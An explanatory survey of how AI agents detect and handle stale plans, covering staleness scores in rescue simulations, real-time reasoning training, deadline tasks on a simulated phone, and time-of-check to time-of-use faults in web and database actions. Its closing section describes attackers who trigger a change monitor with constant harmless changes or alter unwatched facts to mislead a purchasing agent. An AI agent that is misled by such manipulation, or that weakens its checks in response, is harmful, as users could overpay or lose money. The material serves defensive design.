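Zheng and colleagues give their agent an explicit test for stale plans. They used HAZARD, a simulation in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. Each object is worth 5 points or 1, and loses half its value if damaged and all of it if destroyed. An agent's value rate is the value it rescues divided by the total value at the start.

Their agent is called RRARA, for Rapid-Reflex Async-Reflect Agent. In the full version, an LLM "preplanner" writes an ordered list of objects to fetch, and ordinary software works through the list without calling the model again. The agent discards the list when its staleness score reaches 0.6:

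Stale = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The λs are weights, and each S measures one kind of change since the planner's snapshot:

- S_T measures how much time has passed.
- S_A measures how far the agent has moved.
- S_O is the share of objects that have changed. An object counts as changed if its position, its visibility or whether it has been rescued differs from the snapshot. Each object has a weight of 1 + βv, where v is the higher of its values at the two times.
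- S_H is the average change across a map of the hazard, such as temperature, divided by the highest reading on either map. It is zero if there is no map.

Zheng and colleagues don't give formulas for S_T and S_A, or values for β and the λs, so this example uses assumed values: every λ is 0.25, β is 1, S_T is 0.5 and S_A is 0.4. The agent is in a flooded room with a bag worth 5, which has a weight of 6, and a hairbrush and a cup worth 1 each, which each have a weight of 2. The bag floats away and the other objects stay put, so S_O is 6/10, or 0.6. At four points on the map, the water has risen from 0, 0, 10 and 20 centimetres to 0, 10, 20 and 20. The average change is 5 centimetres, and dividing that by the highest reading, 20, gives an S_H of 0.25.

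The staleness score is then 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.25), or 0.44. The agent keeps its plan, although the most valuable object on the list is gone. Even if all three objects had floated away, the score would be only 0.54.

If the agent had instead rescued the bag as planned, S_O would also be 0.6, because the bag's status would have changed. An object that drops out of view when the agent turns round also counts as changed. Much like the simplest monitor described earlier, the score measures how much the world differs from the snapshot, not whether the rest of the plan still works. Different weights would change the numbers but not correct this fault.

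In RRARA's second check, an LLM called the reflector uses the latest observation to examine the current action, and either approves it or names a better target. The agent keeps moving during this check.

### Did RRARA gain from detecting stale plans?

Zheng and colleagues first measured how much thinking time reduces ordinary planners' performance. The response times below are averages over all three hazards, and the value rates are for fire.

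| Planner | Response time | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.0 s | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 s | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 s | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.1 s | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The planner that performs best when the world pauses for it to think performs worst when the world keeps running. GPT-5 lost half of its value rate even though Zheng and colleagues had set its reasoning effort to the minimum.

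Much of this loss came from inaction rather than stale plans. Across the three hazards, GPT-5 stood still for two thirds of the time and carried out 9 actions per episode, compared with 26 for the fixed rules. A perfect staleness detector would not have reduced that idle time.

The full RRARA had an average value rate of 0.44 across the three hazards, compared with 0.40 for the preplanner alone and 0.25 for GPT-3.5, the best ordinary LLM planner. Most of the improvement therefore came with the preplanner, which calls the LLM less often and commits the agent to a list. In one fire scene, a GPT-5 agent without such a list kept changing its target and rescued nothing.

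Adding the reflector raised the value rate by only 0.04 for the preplanner, but from 0.19 to 0.37 for the fixed rules. But those rules tend to choose nearby objects of low value, so the reflector may mostly have corrected choices that were poor from the start.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 also overstates RRARA's advantage. In RRARA, Zheng and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5, while the GPT-3.5 planner that scored 0.25 did not have that training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 planner trained on 1,000 demonstrations scored 0.35, which reduces RRARA's lead from 0.19 to 0.09.

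No experiment tested the staleness score separately. Zheng and colleagues report no runs that removed the score, changed its threshold or replanned at fixed intervals, and they don't say how often it made the agent discard a plan. The score may therefore have helped a lot, made no difference or made performance worse. The test set was also small, with 25 scenes per hazard.

### Training one model to reason in real time

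Schneider and colleagues question whether an agent needs separate fast and slow models. They train a single model to decide when to keep reasoning and when to act, a method they call real-time reasoning training. They use two games, Frogger, in which a frog crosses traffic, and a version of Snake.

An ordinary agent receives a new observation only after it acts. Suppose such an agent is playing a game of Frogger that advances every 50 tokens. It has written that the row above is free, but it reaches the 50th token without choosing a move. The frog stays where it is and the cars move, but the agent would continue to reason about the old board.

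In Schneider and colleagues' system, the program inserts the new board into the model's text directly after the unfinished reasoning, and the model continues from there. If a car is now about to enter the row above, the model can abandon its plan to move up before acting on it. The system has no separate monitor to raise an alarm. The model has to learn from the game's rewards how to use the new information.

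Training begins with slow games and speeds them up in stages. The interval between game steps starts at 1,600 tokens. For a target of 50 tokens, it shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps. Each row of the table adds one technique to the row above it. The figures are average rewards in Snake, where the maximum is 1.

| Training | Trained tasks: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
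|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a paused world | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| In a running world | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradually faster games | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a running world gave the largest gain, 48 points on average. The new observations, the part aimed directly at stale information, added 10 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came at the slowest speed, with only 0 to 5 points at the two faster speeds. At 50 tokens per step, the model may have too few tokens to use one board before the next arrives. No version combined gradually faster games with the ordinary way of observing, so part of the gain from faster games may also depend on the new observations.

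Schneider and colleagues then compared their method with others in both games. The table shows how much of its reward each method lost when the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50.

| Method | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reasoning training | 18% | 31% |
| Training with a fixed limit on reasoning | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Training in a paused world | at least 97% | at least 97% |

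AgileThinker also did badly in absolute terms. It earned an average of 18% of the possible reward on new tasks across all speeds, the same as the model trained in a paused world earned on its own.

### Does one model make two unnecessary?

These results are a real challenge to AgileThinker, and a few lucky games don't explain them, since each result averages eight runs on each of 256 game layouts. But the conditions were hard on a two-thread design because each step lasted at most 400 tokens. Wen and colleagues gave their agents 4,000 to 32,000 tokens per step, and AgileThinker's reactive thread worked best with about 2,000 tokens in two games and 5,000 in the third. A limit of 500 was already too low.

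The models also differed. Schneider and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 or R1. A small model may be worse at using another model's half-finished reasoning.

Training is the most important difference. Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker from the model trained in a paused world, while their own model had practised under time pressure. The results show that such practice matters a great deal, but they don't show whether one model is better than two, because Schneider and colleagues didn't also train a two-thread agent in a running world.

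Their analysis of failures in Frogger helps to explain the losses. A "real-time error" means that a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, and a "logic error" means that the model made a bad move. On the new task, the model trained in a paused world made no logic errors at any speed, but at 50 tokens per step it lost every game to real-time errors, before it could carry out a stale plan. With a fixed limit on reasoning, there were no real-time errors, but there were logic errors in 76% of games. The model given real-time reasoning training won 69% of games, with real-time errors in 19% and logic errors in 12%.

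An agent that gets hit in 19% of games because it is still reasoning can't be the only safeguard on a robot that works near people. The training teaches the model to act sooner on average, but it sets no upper limit on reaction time. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradual speeding up is impossible outside a simulation, because nobody can slow the physical world down.

### Phone tasks with deadlines

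*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents on 800 tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, taxi and other apps. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, and events such as incoming messages can arrive in the meantime. If a server fails or rejects a request because it is overloaded, the test pauses the clock and later adds only the time the model took to generate its answer.

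One group of tasks, called Time, depends on deadlines. In one task, the agent asks several colleagues who is going to order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Another group, Adaptability, requires the agent to change its plan in response to events, such as a friend proposing a different time for a viewing.

More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on Execution, a group of tasks without such deadlines, and made its results on Time worse.

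| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues repeated the Time tasks with a clock that ignored the model's generation time. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 therefore failed about a third of the tasks because it was too slow, but it failed the rest even with the changed clock. Some of those require several actions within a short period, which an agent that takes one action at a time can't always manage.

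These results are from 2025, as are all the entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, where the highest Time score is 8.5%. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) ran all 800 tasks on 15 combinations of a newer model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages to it. The best combination solved 62.8% of all the tasks, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5 in the original test. No combination solved more than 34.4% of the Time tasks or 37.5% of the Adaptability tasks.

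The best Time score is about four times what it was a year earlier, but agents still fail about two thirds of these tasks. The newer scores also depend on how fast each harness and server is, as Jung and colleagues point out, so they don't show how much of the progress came from better decisions rather than faster responses.

### How quickly do agents notice a change?

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring detection. In the system it describes, a main model divides a task among helper models and gives each one a goal and a set of tools. In many such systems, the main model can revise these instructions only when a helper has finished.

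Feng and colleagues calculate how waiting for a helper to finish affects the main model's chance of saving a task. Suppose the helper works for 40 steps, something goes wrong at a random point, and the main model must step in within 5 steps to save the task. If it has to wait until the helper finishes, it will be in time only if the fault occurs in the last 5 steps, a one-in-eight chance. This chance falls as the helper works alone for longer.

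PORCHESTRA, a system by Feng and colleagues, lets a helper stop at any point, report what has changed and ask for new instructions. To test this, they withdrew a tool at a random moment while a helper was working. PORCHESTRA recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also tried having the main model check on the helper every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks led to more recoveries and shorter delays but cost more. On Gaia2 tasks, frequent checks helped with Adaptability but could lower overall success by interrupting the helpers.

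A helper that tries to use a missing tool presumably gets an error. A meeting that has moved to another day is harder to detect, because the calendar app works just as before. Depending on the model, PORCHESTRA solved 31% to 47% of the Adaptability tasks, which include changes of this kind. A single agent without helpers solved 22% to 38%. AutoAgents, which fixes its helpers' roles before work begins, solved none with any of the three models. Each figure is based on only 32 tasks.

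The experiment with the withdrawn tool also doesn't measure false alarms. A helper that asked for new instructions after every step would notice each missing tool almost at once but get little work done. A fuller test would include runs that withdraw a tool the rest of the plan needs and runs that withdraw one it doesn't, and would count how often the helper stopped in each case.

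## How can software agents avoid acting on pages, files and accounts that have changed?

Suppose a user allows a software agent to buy a plane ticket for at most $600. The agent reads a price of $500, then spends a minute reasoning about baggage rules and connections. During that minute the airline raises the price to $700. The agent submits the order without checking again and pays $100 more than the user allowed. The plan assumption, "the ticket costs at most $600", was true when the agent checked the price but not when it submitted the order. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, and it can also affect files, calendars and bank balances.

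A delivery robot has to check for itself whether a door is still open, but a software agent can sometimes rely on the system it is using to make the check. For example, an airline's database holds the current price, so it can compare that price with the user's limit when the order arrives and refuse the order if the price is too high. This is the most reliable remedy, but many websites don't offer it.

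### Will the agent check again by itself?

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models recheck information before acting on it. In one task, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the location in the clinic's records changed after the agent had read it. The page with the new location was available throughout. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts when the confirmation page gave no extra information, 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the record, and 15 of 16 when it also showed the current location.

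In a second task, an insurer's payment limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 looked up the limit again unprompted and was right all 10 times. Claude Sonnet 5 was right once in 10 attempts. It was right 9 times when the approval page displayed the current policy, but that gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study. A model that rechecks in one program may not do so in another, so designers shouldn't rely on models to recheck.

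### Ordinary changes and deliberate ones

Most changes have nothing to do with the agent. Other customers buy seats, colleagues edit files and advertisements finish loading. If a price changes every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes between the agent reading the page and acting on it is about 10% when that gap is one minute, but only 1 in 6,000 when it is 0.1 seconds. Shortening the gap is therefore a good defence against changes of this kind.

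Checking a page or file before acting on it is a weaker defence against an attacker who can change it. The attacker can try to make the change just after the agent has looked, so the average rate of change no longer indicates the risk. Only a check that happens together with the action leaves no time for such a change.

### Shortening the gap between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the gaps between an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to programs such as a calendar or a bank. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. They removed tasks designed for a different kind of attack and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs a check and a later use. They judged 56 of the remaining 66 tasks to be vulnerable. In each of these, an early call reads something, such as an inbox, and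 a later call depends on it being unchanged. A task counted as vulnerable if a change could do harm, even if nobody had exploited the gap.

They tried three defences:

- Prompt rewriting has an LLM reword the user's request to encourage the agent to check immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable.
- State integrity monitoring has an LLM read the tools' descriptions and mark pairs of calls that could form a check and a use. The monitor halts the agent before it completes a marked pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
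- Tool fusing combines a marked pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't stop to reason between the two calls. In the chat tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 12% is so far below the share of vulnerable plans.

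Many flaws remained partly because the requests were so specific that rewording them left the agent little choice of tools. The detector was the larger weakness. It used only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request or the agent's plan, and the fusing step can combine only the pairs that the detector marks. The monitor also doesn't check whether anything has changed, so it would halt the agent at a marked pair even if nobody had touched the inbox. A fused tool still leaves 0.07 seconds in which somebody could change the inbox.

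### Checking a web page before each click

A page can also change within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads over part of the page after the agent has decided where to click, so the click lands on the advertisement.

Researchers measured the time between an agent capturing a page and its action reaching that page. A single reasoning step typically took 5 to 15 seconds. To test what happens when a page changes in that time, they built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real sites. The cases involve buttons and links that move or disappear, values such as prices that change, or codes that expire.

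All ten open-source agents in the test failed whenever a value had changed or a code had expired. Seven also failed whenever the layout changed. The other three, which select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, avoided those failures. In total, the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

That figure overstates the risk in everyday use, because the pages built for the test were designed to change while the agent was reasoning. In two of the real cases, the agent was marked as failing if it reported a share or Bitcoin price that had since moved. These prices change every few seconds, so a person reading them aloud might also fail.

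One defence uses two functions built into web browsers. One records changes to the page's elements, text and important attributes, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements. Recording starts when the agent captures the page. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks the records and, if it finds any change, cancels the action and alerts the user.

With this check, one of the ten agents went from failing all 14 cases to failing none in ten runs of each. Instructing the agent to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and reduced the gap to about 0.13 seconds. When Jiang and colleagues timed changes to hit the remaining gap, 5 of 2,000 attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

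The check also monitors only the page, so it can't detect a price change in the airline's database until the page refreshes. It can't separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones, so it may cancel a purchase because an advertisement rotated. The results count only the failures prevented, not how often false alarms kept the agent from finishing its task.

### Making the check and the action one operation

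Suppose two agents try to buy the last seat. Both read "1 seat", and both submit an order. If the database carries out each order without checking that the seat is still available, it sells the seat twice. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of race as two agents reading the same version of a record and both saving changes based on it. Having each agent check again before ordering makes the race less likely, but both could still check before either buys.

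A conditional write prevents it. The agent sends the database an instruction together with the conditions under which to carry it out:

`UPDATE flights SET seats = seats - 1 WHERE flight = 'F12' AND price <= 600 AND seats >= 1`

The database checks the conditions and reserves the seat as one operation that no other order can interrupt. It then returns the number of records it changed. If that number is 1, the agent has the seat. If it is 0, a condition failed and nothing has changed, so the agent has to reconsider its plan.

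A cruder condition uses a version number, which goes up whenever anybody changes the record. If the agent read version 17, it can ask the database to accept the order only if the version is still 17. The two kinds of condition give different results:

| Change while the agent is reasoning | No condition | Version must still be 17 | Price at most $600, seat free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises to $700 | Overpays | Refused | Refused |
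| Somebody buys the last seat | Sells a seat that doesn't exist | Refused | Refused |
| Price falls to $450 | Buys | Refused | Buys |
| Airline corrects a spelling mistake | Buys | Refused | Buys |
| Airline stops including baggage | Buys without baggage | Refused | Buys without baggage |

The version number produces false alarms in the third and fourth rows, and each one makes a slow agent reason for another minute. Suppose the record changes once a minute on average, but in a way that matters only once every ten minutes. The earlier formula for replanning after a stale result then gives an average of 163 seconds to place an order if the agent checks the version number, and 66 seconds if it checks the specific conditions. The last row shows the opposite error, where the check misses a change that matters because somebody forgot to include a condition. Regression can derive the conditions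 from a plan, but it will find this one only if the action descriptions include baggage.

Databases offer three other methods:

- A lock reserves the record for one user and makes everyone else wait. If the agent takes the lock before it starts reasoning, nobody else can buy a ticket for a minute, and if it crashes, they may wait much longer.
- A lease is a lock that expires, like a ticket site's promise to hold a seat for five minutes. If the agent reasons for six, somebody else may have the seat by then. The database can guard against a late order by giving each lease a higher number than the last and rejecting old numbers, which engineers call fencing tokens.
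- A transaction groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none does. It can take the seat and charge the account together. In its strictest form, called serializable, the result is the same as if transactions had run one at a time.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, point out that it is impractical to keep one transaction open while an agent reasons, consults other systems and waits for people. It is better to reason first, then run a short transaction that rereads the important facts, checks them and acts. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that the two classical ways of keeping transactions from interfering with each other, locking records and checking for conflicts at the end, are both inadequate for agents.

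### How the database methods compare

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. The tests used a real database and forced a change between the check and the operation. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe result | Safe action blocked | Completed safely |
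|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version number | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Conditional write on specific facts | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock during check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The separate check did not help when a change came between the check and the write. In another test, where changes came at random times, the unsafe-write rate was at most 0.2% with the check and reached 66% without one. A quick recheck therefore works well against ordinary changes, but not against someone who can choose when to make a change. The lock did best because it made the other user wait until the agent had finished, so some harmful changes came too late to affect the action. All the methods took about a millisecond or less.

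The software that runs the agent should keep the version number itself. When the models had to copy the number into their requests, Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong number 44% of the time. If the wrong number matched the record's new version, the database accepted the stale request. This made 15% of that model's decisions unsafe, while the same requests caused no unsafe writes when the software supplied the number.

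Even a correct conditional write protects only against changes to the facts it checks. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions left out, including an expired approval and a used-up quota, and the conditional write went ahead in all five cases. Checking the record's version number stopped the write in three cases but not in the other two, because those changes were in other database tables and didn't alter the record's version.

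Adding the missing condition didn't always help. In one case, an agent was deleting a file while another program was registering that it needed the file. The agent checked the register as it stood before the new entry was saved, so it deleted the file in all 100 trials. The error disappeared only when both programs had to lock the same record before proceeding.

An agent may repeat a request after it is refused. Four small models repeated an unsafe request 48% of the time when the refusal mentioned only a new version and came with possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message identified the failed condition and gave the current value. Clear messages reduce unsafe retries, but the database still has to enforce the check.

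### Why many websites do not allow this

An agent can attach conditions to an action only if the system it is acting on accepts them. Some programming interfaces do, and HTTP, the web's protocol, has a standard way to request a change that takes effect only if the page or file is still the version the agent read. Stock exchanges have long offered the public something similar in limit orders, such as an order to buy a share only if the price is $600 or less.

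Jiang and colleagues explain that browsers treat an agent's clicks like any others and have no standard way to hold a page still while the agent decides. They propose two additions. One would briefly freeze a small part of the page, and the other would carry out a click only if a stated condition still held, such as the button being the one the agent chose. Either would stop a click meant for a "Buy" button from landing on a new advertisement, but when the agent is buying a flight, the airline's server would still have to check the price.

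Until then, the agent can use a programming interface if there is one. If a site holds tickets during checkout, the agent can reserve a ticket, read the final price and then pay. The reservation works as a lease if it covers the price as well as the seat.

### Actions that cannot be undone

If an agent places an order based on outdated information, it may be able to cancel it. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, under which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the original state. Booking a hotel with free cancellation comes close to meeting this definition, but sending an email does not.

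For long tasks, programmers often use a "saga", in which each step has a matching step that compensates for it. If an agent buys a flight and then finds that the hotel is full, the saga cancels the flight. *Atomix* (2026) points out that a saga can't prevent an irreversible message from going out. Its system therefore holds such actions back until the rest of the transaction is settled. In a test of 1,000 messages, half of them invalid, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the others. The system in *Cordon* (2026) similarly prepares all the effects and validates them together before releasing them.

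Delaying an action makes the final check more important, because the facts behind the action get older while it waits. If the agent can't tie that check to the action, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking the action if it is irreversible, even though this will sometimes stop a good one.

### Approvals that expire before the action

Many agents need approval from a person or another program before they spend money or delete data. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) observes that such an approval can be genuine but out of date. If a manager approves an $80 refund at 10:00 and the agent pays it at 14:00, a colleague may have paid the customer in the meantime.

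In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approved actions become unacceptable without an attacker's involvement. In five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, they rechecked approved actions eight time steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable.

Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, calculated by dividing the gap between the observed value and the limit by the recent average change per step. If the ticket costs $560, the limit is $600 and the price has been moving by about $10 per step, the approval lasts four steps. The lifetime starts at the observation on which the approval is based, so it includes the time spent deciding. The share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

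Shraga and colleagues reported the effect on performance for only one system. There, this method did as well as having no expiry at all, while a fixed age limit for every approval did clearly worse. They used a perfect checker to give the approvals, so the experiment doesn't measure how the method works when an LLM makes mistakes. The method also assumes that recent changes are a guide to the next one, but a price that has barely moved all day can still suddenly jump by $200.

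An approval can also become invalid because something changes elsewhere. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses rules that depend on a budget shared by several agents. If $100 remains and two agents each get permission to spend $80, both permissions are correct when given, but together they exceed the budget. Some systems described in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) check a one-time approval and use it up in a single operation, so no agent can use it twice.

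Asking people to approve everything again can produce too many requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this wears people down and leads them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. A manager could instead approve the refund with conditions, "if nobody has refunded this order and the limit is at least $80", and the software could check them when it pays.

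### Long tasks and early findings

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) traces stale files, pages and permissions to the same fault, which is that a system checks something once and trusts it from then on. The risk can build up over a long task. Suppose an agent spends two hours planning a trip around 20 facts that it looked up at the start, and each fact changes once a day on average. If the changes are independent, there is only a 19% chance that all 20 are still correct at the end.

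Reading everything again just before booking would catch the changes, but many of them won't matter. The system by Lyu and colleagues records which conditions each decision depends on and tests only those that a change could affect. In their example, an agent has proposed an £80 refund for a faulty product, under a limit of £100:

- If the customer's name changes, the system updates the name and keeps the refund.
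- If the limit falls to £90, it keeps the refund as it is.
- If somebody corrects the record to say that the product wasn't faulty, it asks the agent to plan again.
- If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid, it blocks the refund.

In a test with stored tasks, the system checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a system that checked them all. It also chose the right response in all 210,000 runs of its main test. Those runs repeated 15 cases, and developers had written the conditions by hand, so the result confirms that the system follows its rules. It doesn't show whether anyone can list the right conditions for a two-hour task, which is a harder problem.

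### Turning the monitor against the agent

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to trigger it constantly. If a page keeps changing in harmless ways, a monitor that cancels the action after any change will never let the agent finish. The user may then start to ignore the alerts or switch the monitor off. A monitor that lets the next action through after a fixed number of alarms, as LivePlan does after five blocks in a row, is also risky, because the attacker can cause that many false alarms.

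Specific conditions are harder to abuse in this way, since a flickering advertisement doesn't change whether the price is at most $600. After repeated alarms, the agent should also do something safe, such as leaving the site or handing the task to a person, instead of weakening the check.

In the opposite attack, the attacker leaves every watched fact unchanged and alters something else. A seller might keep the price at $500 but add a large fee or change the refund terms. A version number from a trustworthy database would reveal the change, but a dishonest seller controls the version number as well as the page. So the most important conditions should be checked somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the user's bank refuses any payment over $600, the agent can't overspend on that order, whatever the page displays.
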